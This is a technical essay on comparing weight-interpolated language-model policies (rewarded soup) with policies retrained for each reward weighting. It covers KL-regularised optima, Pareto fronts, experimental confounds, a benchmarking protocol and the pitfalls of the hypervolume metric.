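# Benchmarking weight-interpolated policies against policies retrained for each reward weighting

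## Retraining for each reward weighting, or interpolating weights

Language models are first trained on large amounts of text, then fine-tuned in a shorter second stage to fit some measure of a good answer. Usually several measures matter, and they conflict. A fuller summary of a news article has more room for errors, and an assistant that refuses every doubtful request is harmless but not very useful. Users also differ in the balance they want. A developer can offer a range of balances by training a separate model for each choice of how much each measure counts. Alternatively, the developer can train one model per measure and produce the balances in between by averaging the models' weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, in different proportions. Averaging takes far less computation, but experiments are needed to determine how much quality it gives up.

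### Training against a reward

A *reward* is a function r(x, y) that turns a prompt x and a response y into a number. For most qualities nobody can write the function down, so researchers learn it from human choices. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed labelers four continuations of a text and asked for the best one. They trained a second network, the reward model, to give the chosen continuation the highest score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe a version that uses pairs of responses. It assumes that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ is the logistic function, and fits r to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary.

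The language model is the *policy*, and π(y|x) is the probability that it produces response y to prompt x. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Maximising the score alone goes wrong because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard warning that the policy may exploit the reward model's errors. Ziegler and colleagues noted that optimising their sentiment reward without a constraint would lead to incoherent text.

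The usual remedy is a charge for moving away from the starting model, π₀. It is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] over the policy's own responses, multiplied by a constant β. Now suppose there are N rewards. A reward weighting μ is a set of non-negative numbers, summing to 1, that fix how much each reward counts. Training then looks for the policy that maximises

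E[ Σᵢ μᵢ rᵢ(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

which is the form that Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, give for several objectives. The scale of the rewards matters here: double every score from r₁, and the same μ counts the first reward twice as heavily.

This problem has an exact solution. Let r stand for the weighted sum. For a single prompt, treat the probabilities π(y|x) as free numbers that must add up to 1, and set the derivative of the objective to zero. The result is log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] = r(x, y)/β + constant, and therefore

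π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The optimum is the starting distribution, reweighted by the exponential of reward over β. *EXACT* (2026) sets out the derivation and adds that the solution is unique, since the objective is strictly concave in the probabilities. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the same formula as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior. A very large β leaves the policy where it began. As β goes to zero, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, the probability concentrates on the highest-reward responses among those the starting model could produce at all.

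Nobody computes this distribution in practice, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. But *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) uses it to express the optimum for a weighted sum of rewards in terms of the optima for each reward alone. If the weights sum to 1 and β is the same throughout, the combined optimum is a weighted geometric mean of the individual optima. For two rewards, this is π₁ raised to the power μ₁, times π₂ raised to the power μ₂, rescaled. In an invented example, a prompt has three possible summaries, all equally likely at the start, and β = 1.

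| Summary | r₁ (completeness) | r₂ (factuality) | Optimum for r₁ | Optimum for r₂ | Optimum for μ = (½, ½) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full but careless | 2 | 0 | 0.574 | 0.078 | 0.274 |
| Accurate but thin | 0 | 2 | 0.078 | 0.574 | 0.274 |
| Balanced | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.348 | 0.348 | 0.452 |

The balanced summary is the most likely only when both rewards count. Flipping a coin between the two single-reward policies gives it a probability of 0.348. Multiplying their probabilities, taking square roots and rescaling gives 0.452, the exact optimum. In principle, the single-reward policies contain all the information needed for any weighting. But this calculation combines output probabilities, whereas weight interpolation averages the policies' parameters.

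### The two procedures

Retraining goes by the names MORL (multi-objective reinforcement learning) and, where the rewards come from human feedback, MORLHF. It runs as follows.

1. Choose M reward weightings. For two rewards a common grid is (1, 0), (0.9, 0.1) and so on to (0, 1), eleven in all. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, used this grid for summaries of Reddit posts.
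2. For each weighting, go back to the shared start and run reinforcement learning on the μ-weighted sum of the rewards. This yields M retrained policies.
3. Once a user's preference is known, pick the retrained policy that serves it best on validation prompts.

*Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) introduced the form of interpolation studied here, which is called rewarded soup after the paper's title.

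1. For each of the N rewards, run reinforcement learning on that reward alone, always from the shared start. The results are the endpoint policies, with weights θ₁ to θ_N.
2. Choose interpolation coefficients λ₁ to λ_N, again non-negative and summing to 1, and compute the averaged weights Σᵢ λᵢθᵢ. These weights define the interpolated policy. No further training takes place.
3. To serve a user, either set λ equal to the user's μ or try several values of λ on validation prompts and keep the best.

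With two rewards and eleven weightings, retraining takes eleven runs and interpolation takes two. A study comparing the methods needs only eleven runs in total, because the runs at the corner weightings (1, 0) and (0, 1), which put all the weight on one reward, also produce the endpoint policies for interpolation. With three rewards and the same grid spacing, retraining takes 66 runs and interpolation takes three. A coarser grid saves runs, but Rame and colleagues argue for a fine one because a small change in preference can change the best policy substantially.

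Interpolating weights saves compute only in training. Evaluating the interpolated policies still requires generating responses and running the reward models on them for every λ. Each interpolated policy is a single ordinary model, so it takes no more compute to run than the model it started from. Shi and colleagues combine the endpoint policies' predictions instead of their weights, so their method must run all N models for every token.

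More recently, Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, try to avoid both procedures by training a single policy that takes the reward weighting as text in its prompt. They report that this took 8.95 GPU hours, a tenth of what training a policy for each weighting took. They use retraining and rewarded soup as baselines.

### Dominance and the Pareto front

A policy scored on two rewards is a point in a plane. Four invented policies:

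```
reward 2
0.8 |   A
0.6 |           B
0.4 |       D
0.2 |               C
0.0 +---+---+---+---+---+
    0  0.2 0.4 0.6 0.8 1.0   reward 1
```

*One Policy, Many Styles* (2026) defines one policy as *dominating* another if it is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one. B dominates D because it scores 0.6 on both rewards and D scores 0.4. A does not dominate D because it scores higher on reward 2 but lower on reward 1. The *Pareto front* is the set of policies that no other policy dominates, here A, B and C. Nobody has a reason to choose D, but the choice among the other three depends on how much each reward counts.

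Retrained policies are the natural candidates for the front because of a guarantee that Lee, Cho and Park describe. If a policy maximises a weighted sum of rewards and every weight is positive, no other policy can improve one reward without lowering another, since that would increase the sum. The guarantee is weaker at a corner weighting, where a reward with zero weight might still be increased without lowering any other.

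But this argument is only about reward. Once the objective includes the KL penalty, a policy trained with a smaller β may well outscore the retrained policy on every reward because it can move further from the initial policy. Better data or a better algorithm could have the same effect. Rame and colleagues accept this and define the front relative to a training procedure, as the best that fine-tuning can reach with everything except the rewards held fixed.

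### The two working hypotheses

Let Rₖ(θ) be the average score on reward k of the policy with weights θ. Rame and colleagues rest rewarded soup on two claims, which they call working hypotheses because they had experiments for them and no general proof. One concerns connectivity. For every choice of λ and every reward k,

Rₖ(Σᵢ λᵢθᵢ) ≥ Σᵢ λᵢ Rₖ(θᵢ).

This condition requires the policy with averaged weights to score, on each reward, at least the average of the endpoint policies' scores. For example, let A and C in the plot be the endpoint policies, with λ = (½, ½). Their average score is (0.5, 0.5), so the interpolated policy must score at least 0.5 on both rewards. It meets the condition at B but not at D. In the plot, the interpolated policies must lie on or above the chord, the straight line from A to C.

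The other claim is that the interpolated policies { Σᵢ λᵢθᵢ } cover the Pareto front, meaning that for every policy θ on the front there is a λ with Rₖ(Σᵢ λᵢθᵢ) = Rₖ(θ) for all k. If this is true, then for any reward weighting μ some interpolated policy is as good as the best policy for that μ, so retraining cannot improve on it.

Coverage asks for much more than connectivity. Suppose the interpolated policy lands at B, comfortably above the chord, and a retraining run with μ = (½, ½) reaches (0.7, 0.7). Connectivity survives and coverage is gone, because retraining found a policy that dominates B and every other mixture of A and C might miss it too. Anyone with the endpoint policies can check connectivity without a single retraining run. **Coverage is the claim that a benchmark against retraining tests.**

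Even that test is indirect, because the true front is unknown and the retrained policies only approximate it. Reinforcement learning is noisy, and a retraining run can stop short of its optimum. In some tasks, Rame and colleagues saw interpolated policies score above retrained ones, which cannot happen if the retrained policies are on the front. A tie between the methods is therefore evidence, but not proof, that the interpolated policies cover the front.

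### Why averaging weights can work at all

A neural network is a non-linear function of its weights, so averaging the weights of two good networks can produce a useless one. The straight line in weight space between two networks trained from separate random starts often crosses a severe barrier of high error, as *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) recounts. Two networks have *linear mode connectivity* when there is no such barrier, meaning that each model along the line performs at least as well as the matching weighted average of the two networks' scores. The connectivity hypothesis extends this property to several rewards at once.

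Interpolating weights is a plausible alternative to retraining because the models share a starting point. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls a shared pre-trained start the most important single factor, because fine-tuning moves the weights only a little and the fine-tuned models therefore tend to stay in the same low-error region, or basin. Rame and colleagues show with a Taylor expansion that when the weights are close, the output of the averaged network equals the average of the endpoint networks' outputs, plus an error that grows with the square of the distance between the weights.

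A language model's raw outputs are logits, which are log-probabilities up to a constant, so averaging them amounts to taking a geometric mean, as in the worked example, of the next-word probabilities. Shi and colleagues use this rule, word by word, to approximate the optimum for a weighted sum of rewards. So when the models' weights are close and λ = μ, rewarded soup approximates a rule that itself approximates the optimum. Shi and colleagues also prove that under a KL penalty the optimal policy need not lie anywhere among the interpolated weights.

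Rame and colleagues also reach this conclusion by assuming that each reward falls off quadratically around its endpoint policy: Rᵢ(θ) = Rᵢ(θᵢ) − ηᵢ‖θ − θᵢ‖², where ηᵢ is the steepness. The best policy for a given μ is then exactly an interpolation of the endpoint policies, with λᵢ proportional to μᵢηᵢ. If the second reward falls off four times as steeply as the first, equal reward weights require λ = (0.2, 0.8), so setting λ = μ misses the best policy.

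If the steepness differs from one direction in weight space to another, no single λ is best for all of them, and interpolation loses some reward. Rame and colleagues bound this loss in terms of the largest ratio between the two rewards' steepness in any direction. If the rewards are weighted equally and each drops by the same amount between its own endpoint policy and the other one, a ratio of 2 limits the loss to about 3% of that drop, and a ratio of 10 to about 17%. The bound applies only where the quadratic approximation holds, which again requires the weights to have stayed close.

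How close fine-tuned weights stay depends partly on how long training lasts. In 2023 Rame and colleagues doubled the number of training epochs for news summaries and image captions, and interpolation still worked. But starting from the same weights doesn't guarantee that it will, as *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024) cautions. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that on language tasks, fine-tuning runs from the same pre-trained model may end in different basins from a small set, so two runs can have a barrier between them.

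## What must be held equal in the comparison

Because the true Pareto front is unknown, a benchmark can only measure what interpolation loses relative to retraining when both use the same starting model, algorithm and number of steps. Rame and colleagues therefore change only the reward between runs. Keeping everything else equal takes care, because nominally identical settings can still favour one method.

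### Settings of the training runs

Both methods must start from the same weights, and the plot should include the starting model's scores. In one experiment by Rame and colleagues, a model located objects in images, with separate rewards for small, medium and large objects. Retraining on all three rewards gave about the same scores as the starting model, and so did an equal average of the three endpoint policies. The methods tied because neither had improved on the starting model. Using a starting model already trained on one of the rewards can also make the comparison misleading. Their image-captioning model had already been trained on CIDEr, a caption metric. A second round of training on CIDEr raised neither that metric nor the others, so the starting model had to serve as the CIDEr endpoint.

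The algorithm should also be the same. Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025), in *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, treat retraining and rewarded soup as two extremes of one procedure. Let L₁ and L₂ be the losses for the two rewards, with the KL penalty included, and let η be the learning rate. Make two copies of a model with weights θ, let each copy take one gradient step on its own loss, and average the copies with λ = μ. The result is

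μ₁(θ − η∇L₁) + μ₂(θ − η∇L₂) = θ − η(μ₁∇L₁ + μ₂∇L₂),

which is one step of retraining on the weighted sum. Retraining therefore amounts to averaging after every step, and rewarded soup to averaging once, after the last step. The identity is exact only for plain gradient steps. Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so two averaged Adam steps differ from one Adam step on the sum.

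More training steps tend to favour retraining. Endpoint policies can drift apart as they train, making it less safe to assume that their weights are close, whereas a retrained policy should only get nearer to its optimum. Models also learn some rewards faster than others. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to solve maths problems accurately, concisely and clearly in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*. Conciseness improved quickly and then levelled off, while accuracy needed continued training throughout. If every run has the same number of steps, the endpoint policy for an easy reward may keep moving away from its starting point for most of the run without improving. A run on mixed rewards may stop before the harder reward has levelled off. Reward curves for every run would show either problem.

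A large KL coefficient β has the opposite effect, because it keeps all policies near the starting model, where averaging is safest. In the limit, both methods return the starting model and score the same. The value of β means little without the scale of the reward r, because the optimum depends only on r/β. Rame and colleagues used a β of 0.05 for summaries and 0.2 for their other language tasks, but the reward models differed, so these values do not show which policies could move further from the starting model.

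Adapter rank is easier to overlook. Many experiments freeze the original weight matrices and train low-rank adapters (LoRA). For each matrix, training adjusts two thin matrices, B and A, and the model adds their product BA to the frozen weights. The rank is the inner dimension of this product, and it limits how complex the change to the weights can be. Averaging two endpoint policies gives the change λ₁B₁A₁ + λ₂B₂A₂, which can have rank 16 if each adapter has rank 8, while a policy retrained with a rank-8 adapter is limited to rank 8. This favours interpolation in principle, and retraining one policy at rank 16 would show whether it matters. Averaging B and A separately is an error that hurts interpolation, because the product of the averages contains the cross terms B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, which neither run trained.

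### Reward scaling

Suppose scores on the starting model's responses have a standard deviation of 4 for r₁ and 1 for r₂. Equal weights then give r₁ four times the influence of r₂. An evenly spaced grid of μ will produce retrained policies that cluster near the r₁ end of the front and cover the rest thinly. Interpolation can fill such a gap by trying more values of λ, without further training. The remedy is to divide each reward by its standard deviation, measured once on the starting model's responses, and to use the same constants in every run and in the final scoring.

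Some algorithms rescale rewards during training. Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) generates several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. A variant called GDPO standardises each reward within the group before adding them up. Karouzos and Aletras (2026) note in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* that the scale of each reward then depends on the group, so training need not maximise any fixed weighted sum of the raw rewards.

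Whether interpolation beats retraining can depend on how the retrained policies were trained. Karouzos and Aletras trained policies at five reward weightings with both GRPO and GDPO, and also interpolated between the two GDPO endpoint policies. When a nine-billion-parameter model had to solve maths problems while following format instructions, the GRPO policies had a hypervolume (the area of reward combinations that a set of policies dominates) of 0.695, the interpolated policies 0.685 and the GDPO policies 0.675. Only the GDPO policies share a training procedure with the interpolation endpoints. Even that comparison is uneven, because it sets eleven interpolated policies against five retrained ones, and adding policies to a set can raise its hypervolume but not lower it.

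### KL beside the rewards

Equal β does not guarantee equal KL. If two rewards are uncorrelated and have the same variance, their equal-weight average has half the variance of either one. For small moves, the KL of the exact optimum is about Var(r)/(2β²), so the ideal policy for μ = (½, ½) has about half the KL of the endpoint policies. Combining the endpoint optima gives the same KL. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the weighted sum, which restores the full variance. In this idealised case, the retrained policy has about twice the KL of the interpolated one at the same β.

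A difference in KL can change which policy scores higher. Suppose a retrained policy has a weighted reward of 1.65 and a KL of 14, and an interpolated policy has 1.50 and 8. The retrained policy has the higher reward, but with β = 0.05, the penalised objective that training was supposed to maximise is 1.65 − 0.70 = 0.95 for the retrained policy and 1.50 − 0.40 = 1.10 for the interpolated one. Reward models are also less reliable far from the starting policy, so extra reward at a much higher KL is weaker evidence of better answers. Estimating the KL takes little work, because it is an average over responses that the policy has already generated for the test.

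### Checkpoints, decoding and test prompts

Training produces many intermediate versions of a policy, or checkpoints. Lu and colleagues build fronts from every checkpoint that no other dominates, so a single run can supply several points. Karouzos and Aletras evaluate only the final checkpoint. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) reports the best checkpoint for each baseline, including retraining and rewarded soup. Any of these rules can be fair if applied to both methods, though "best" needs a definition when there are several rewards. The checkpoint that scores highest on its own reward may also be the farthest from the starting weights, and therefore poorly suited to averaging.

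Choosing λ on the test prompts inflates the chosen policy's score. If eleven equally good policies have independent measurement errors with standard deviation s, the highest score among them will be about 1.6s too high on average. Neighbouring values of λ give similar policies with similar errors, so the actual inflation is smaller, but it mostly favours interpolation, where trying another λ takes little compute. Rame and colleagues avoid this by choosing λ on validation data or setting it equal to μ.

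Decoding, the procedure for picking each next word, can hide differences between policies. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely word, so two slightly different policies may write identical text. Karouzos and Aletras suggest this is why five settings of one model received exactly the same pair of scores. Length limits can also hide differences. Rame and colleagues drew the output length at random between 16 and 32, and several of their printed summaries break off in mid-sentence, which leaves little room for any method to raise a completeness reward. When decoding involves chance, using the same random numbers for every policy helps. Rame and colleagues did this in their image-generation tests by giving every model the same starting noise for a given prompt.

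Both methods must be tested on the same prompts, which must be absent from training and numerous enough to tell the methods apart. In one task, Karouzos and Aletras had models rewrite 111 comments to conceal personal details. They report that one setting of their method beat a retrained policy on both rewards, but the concealment scores, 0.4595 against 0.4505, differ by only one comment (51 against 50).

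### What counts as a retraining baseline

A full grid of retrained policies tests the whole front, but it takes a lot of compute. Rame and colleagues ran one for their two summary tasks and trained only at μ = (½, ½) for the other language tasks. A midpoint test can refute the claim that interpolation covers the front but can't establish it. The midpoint is still a reasonable place to test, because their bound on the loss from interpolation is largest at equal weights if each reward drops by the same amount between the endpoint policies. With unequal drops, the worst case may be at another weighting.

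A single model that receives μ as an input, like the one Lee, Cho and Park trained, has to learn every weighting in one run, so it is not a retraining baseline. In Karouzos and Aletras's experiments, a model with the weighting in its prompt trained on 32,000 responses in total, the same number that each retrained policy used for a single weighting. Beating such a model may be a useful result, but it doesn't show that interpolation matches retraining.

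Even a proper grid can be a weak baseline if its policies were trained badly. Lu and colleagues compared fixed weights with weights that change during training. With half the weight on accuracy and a quarter each on conciseness and clarity, policies trained with REINFORCE, a basic algorithm, averaged 0.789 for accuracy, 837 tokens in length and 0.977 for clarity. To meet the assumptions of a new method, they then changed the learning-rate schedule, dropped the KL penalty and effectively disabled clipping, which limits the size of updates. Under these settings, the same fixed weighting averaged 0.764, 1,375 tokens and 0.830, while the new method reached 0.802, 1,202 tokens and 0.868. The new method beat the fixed-weight policies from the same experiment on every measure, but it beat the earlier ones only on accuracy.

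Uneven tuning can also favour interpolation. If researchers tune the learning rate on single-reward runs and reuse it for every mixture, it is tuned for the endpoint policies but not for the other retrained policies. A partial check requires no extra training. Each retrained policy should score at least as well on its own objective, including the KL penalty, as the policies trained for neighbouring weightings. If it falls short by more than noise can explain, it has not reached its optimum, and a tie with interpolation is weak evidence that interpolation matches retraining.

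Another check is to compare the endpoint policies, which belong to both sets and must score the same in each. For the model Olmo 3 7B, Karouzos and Aletras report that helpfulness changes by 2.95 points between the ends of the interpolated set. The five GDPO policies, which should include the same two endpoints, differ in helpfulness by at most 0.53 points. The two figures cannot both describe the same endpoint policies, so interpolation's large lead in hypervolume on this model (0.624 against 0.463) is weak evidence about how the two methods compare.

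### Equal cost per policy and equal total cost

Giving every training run the same budget isolates the performance lost by averaging weights, but an interpolated policy still draws on two runs and a retrained policy on one. Rame and colleagues suspect that averaging also smooths out some training noise, which might explain why interpolated policies sometimes score higher than retrained ones. To test this, one could train two policies on the same reward weighting μ with different random seeds and average their weights.

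A developer with a fixed budget needs a comparison at equal total compute. In Karouzos and Aletras's setup, each training run makes 500 updates on 64 responses each, or 32,000 in total. Interpolation takes two runs, while the retrained set takes five. There are several ways to equalize the compute.

| Design | Interpolation | Retraining | Training responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cost per run | 2 runs × 500 updates | 5 runs × 500 updates | 64,000 against 160,000 |
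| Equal total, shorter retraining | 2 × 500 | 5 × 200 | 64,000 each |
| Equal total, fewer weightings | 2 × 500 | 2 × 500 | 64,000 each |
| Equal total, longer endpoint runs | 2 × 1,250 | 5 × 500 | 160,000 each |

Shorter retraining runs may stop too early, and longer endpoint runs may produce weights that are too far apart to average well. Retraining for only two weightings produces no policy for users who want a weighting in between.

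The number of training runs can change which method wins, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the retrained front is a quarter circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1), users' preferences are spread evenly from one reward to the other, and each user gets the best available policy. Two retrained policies, one at each end, give an average weighted reward of 0.75. Five evenly spaced weightings give 0.807, and a separate policy for every user would give 0.812. If interpolation averages 0.80, it beats retraining by 0.05 when both use two runs, but trails by 0.007 when retraining uses five.

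Rame and colleagues average over every possible choice of weightings from the grid and find that retraining needs many more than two runs to match interpolation. That average includes poor choices, such as two neighbouring weightings at the same end. A developer would space the weightings out and so need fewer runs. A developer with five runs can also combine the methods. In image captioning, Rame and colleagues got a better front by adding a policy retrained at the midpoint to the policies they interpolated.

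### Evaluation noise and training noise

A score depends on which prompts happened to be in the test set. The bootstrap estimates this evaluation noise by drawing prompts at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original, recomputing the difference between the methods, and repeating this about a thousand times. The middle 95% of these differences form a confidence interval. Each draw should keep both policies' scores for a prompt together, because hard prompts tend to be hard for both. If the scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8, pairing them makes the interval less than half as wide as treating them as independent would.

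Resampling cannot show how the results would differ with another training run. A different seed changes the order of the data and the responses the policy generates during training, which can lead to different final weights. Only repeated training measures this variation. The usual 95% interval for a mean extends about 2.5 standard deviations either way with three seeds and about 1.2 with five, so the two extra seeds make the estimate much more precise.

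Published comparisons on language models rarely offer either kind of interval. Karouzos and Aletras give single values without repeated runs, and Rame and colleagues describe no repeats for their language models. For captioning, Rame and colleagues trained two policies per reward with different seeds, and interpolation stayed above the chord despite some visible randomness. This supports connectivity but does not show whether the gap to retraining exceeds the noise. For simulated walking, they varied hyperparameters and got similar results. Repeated runs are more common where training takes less compute. *LEMUR* (2026), a study of simulated control tasks, reports means and standard deviations over five seeds.

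### A protocol for two rewards

1. Choose one starting model and separate the prompts into training, validation and test sets. Score the start's responses to the validation prompts, divide each reward by its standard deviation and fix those constants.
2. Tune the learning rate and β with the same number of trials at μ = (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). Settle on one β for all runs, along with the number of updates and a checkpoint rule.
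3. Train at μ₁ = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If the runs use adapters, train the midpoint once more at double the rank.
4. Average the endpoint policies' weights at eleven values of λ. With adapters, average the products BA. Confirm that λ = (1, 0) and (0, 1) reproduce the endpoint scores.
5. For each of the five weightings, pick the best λ on the validation prompts. Keep the policy with λ = μ as well.
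6. Generate test responses with identical decoding settings and score them with the same reward models. Record both rewards, the KL from the start and the response length for every policy, including the start.
7. Check each retrained policy against its neighbours on its own penalised objective. Retrain any that falls clearly short.
8. Repeat the endpoint and midpoint runs with four more seeds, which brings the total for the main comparison to 17 runs. Compute the midpoint difference within each seed and report its interval across seeds. Report a bootstrap interval over prompts separately.
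9. Give the results at equal cost per run, then at one equal total, such as two full runs for each method. Count the tuning runs in the totals.

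## Hypervolume and how it can mislead

Once every policy has its test scores, each method has a set of points in the plot of the two rewards. Dominance rarely determines which set is better, because each set usually contains policies that nothing in the other set dominates. Many papers therefore reduce each set to one number, the hypervolume. This measure has good mathematical properties, but it tends to rise with the number of policies in a set, and interpolation can add policies with almost no extra computation.

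### The area a set of policies dominates

Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020), in *The Hypervolume Indicator*, trace the measure to research on optimisation algorithms that return many solutions at once, where early papers called it the "size of the space covered". To compute it, one first picks a reference point r, a pair of scores that is worse than anything of interest. Each policy then dominates the rectangle between r and its own pair of scores. The hypervolume is the total area of these rectangles, with any overlap counted once. Written for rewards to be maximised, as in *Efficient Pareto Manifold Learning with Low-Rank Structure* (2024), it is the area of the region

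{ q : r < q < p for some policy p in the set },

where the inequalities must hold for each reward separately.

With two rewards the calculation is a short sum. Drop the dominated policies, since they add nothing, and sort the rest by reward 1 from lowest to highest. Reward 2 then falls from each policy to the next. If the sorted scores are (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ) and the reference point is (a, b), set x₀ = a and compute

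HV = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁)(yᵢ − b).

Each term is the area of a vertical strip whose width is the step in reward 1 and whose height is the policy's reward 2. In a made-up benchmark with reference point (0, 0), retraining produces three policies and interpolation produces five. Both sets include the two endpoint policies.

| Set | Policy | Width | Height | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | (0.3, 0.9) | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
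| | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.28 |
| | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| | **Total** | | | **0.61** |
| Interpolated | (0.3, 0.9) | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| | (0.5, 0.8) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| | (0.65, 0.65) | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.0975 |
| | (0.8, 0.5) | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| | **Total** | | | **0.6325** |

With more than two rewards, the strips become boxes and their volumes are harder to add up. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) uses a general formula. For two policies, it adds the areas of the two rectangles and subtracts their overlap, so the two endpoint policies above dominate an area of 0.27 + 0.27 − 0.09 = 0.45. The formula has one term for every non-empty subset of the policies, so eleven policies require 2,047 terms. Computers handle that easily, and faster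 algorithms exist. Computation time becomes an obstacle only with many rewards.

Hypervolume is popular largely because it respects dominance. *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (2013) calls it the only common indicator that is strictly Pareto-compliant, meaning that if one set dominates another, it has a higher hypervolume. But a higher hypervolume does not mean that a set dominates the other, or even that anyone would prefer to choose from it.

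### Eleven cheap settings against five trained ones

In the example, the interpolated set has the higher hypervolume, 0.6325 to 0.61, although the retrained policy at (0.7, 0.7) dominates the interpolated midpoint at (0.65, 0.65). The interpolated set doesn't offer a better policy for any reward weighting μ. The point (0.8, 0.5) lies halfway between the retrained policies (0.7, 0.7) and (0.9, 0.3), so its weighted reward is the average of theirs and cannot exceed the higher one. The same is true of (0.5, 0.8), which lies halfway between (0.7, 0.7) and (0.3, 0.9).

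Interpolation's lead comes from having more policies. Keep only the two ends and the middle, so that both methods have three, and interpolation's hypervolume is

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.65 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.5725,

which is below 0.61. The ranking reverses although no policy has changed. It helps to subtract the 0.45 that the shared endpoint policies dominate by themselves. The retrained midpoint adds 0.16 to this and the interpolated midpoint 0.1225. Adding the two extra interpolated policies brings interpolation's share to 0.1825.

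The region dominated by a set of policies has a notch between each pair of neighbours. Another policy on the same front fills part of a notch, so hypervolume rises with the number of policies. The effect is large at the numbers of policies that researchers use. If both methods exactly reach the quarter-circle front used earlier to compare training budgets, five policies at evenly spaced reward weightings have a hypervolume of 0.653, eleven have 0.737, and the whole curve has 0.785. Eleven policies that each scored 5% lower on both rewards would still have a hypervolume of 0.665, more than the five. Users would hardly notice the change from five to eleven policies on the front, which raises their average weighted reward from 0.807 to about 0.811.

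Karouzos and Aletras compare eleven interpolated policies with five retrained ones. With these unequal numbers, a slightly higher hypervolume for interpolation is no evidence that averaging weights preserves performance, and a slightly higher hypervolume for retraining understates how much performance averaging loses.

The extra settings can be an advantage, since they require no extra training and some users benefit from them. A user who requires at least 0.5 on reward 2, and then wants as much of reward 1 as possible, gets 0.8 on reward 1 from the interpolated set but only 0.7 from the retrained one. The comparison should therefore include all eleven settings if it aims to describe what a developer can offer after two training runs. If it aims to measure what averaging loses, it should use the same number of policies from each method, at matching weightings.

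Joining neighbouring points with straight lines also removes most of the effect. The area under the joined lines is 0.69 for the retrained set and 0.675 for all five interpolated policies, so the retrained set scores higher even when every point is kept. A developer who picks at random between two policies for each prompt gets average scores on the line between them. But users then get answers from two different policies, which may matter more to them than the average.

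A high hypervolume can come from a wide range of options or from a single strong policy. Karouzos and Aletras also tested task arithmetic, which adds the two endpoint policies' weight changes with coefficients that need not sum to 1. They evaluated 25 such settings for a nine-billion-parameter model trained to be helpful and harmless, and one of the resulting policies dominated the rest. That policy alone had a hypervolume of 0.760, compared with 0.743 for the set of eleven interpolated policies. It may be a better model than any of those eleven, but on its own it gives users no choice of balance between helpfulness and harmlessness.

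### Reference point, extreme endpoints and scale

For accuracies, zero is a natural reference point because no model can score lower. *Efficient Pareto Manifold Learning with Low-Rank Structure* uses zero for that reason, but for an objective measured as a loss it uses 0.5, which is close to the largest loss observed. Reward-model scores have no such floor, and their zero point is arbitrary, so the evaluator has to choose a reference point. Here are the two example sets again with four choices of reference point.

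| Reference point | Retrained (3) | Interpolated (5) | Interpolation's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | 3.41 | 3.4325 | 0.0225 (0.7%) |
| (0, 0) | 0.61 | 0.6325 | 0.0225 (3.7%) |
| (0.24, 0.24) | 0.2356 | 0.2581 | 0.0225 (9.6%) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.04 | 0.0225 | −0.0175 (−44%) |

The lead is the same in the first three rows. Both sets include the same endpoint policies, which have the highest score on each reward, so lowering the reference point adds the same area to both. Only the percentage changes, so a statement such as "4% more hypervolume" means little without the reference point. In the last row, the reference point has moved past the endpoint policies, so they add no area. The interpolated policies at (0.8, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.8) add none either, because they lie on the boundary. Only the two midpoints still add area, and the retrained one adds more. Choosing (0.5, 0.5) may still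 be reasonable. It could be the starting model's scores, in which case the area counts only policies that improve on both rewards.

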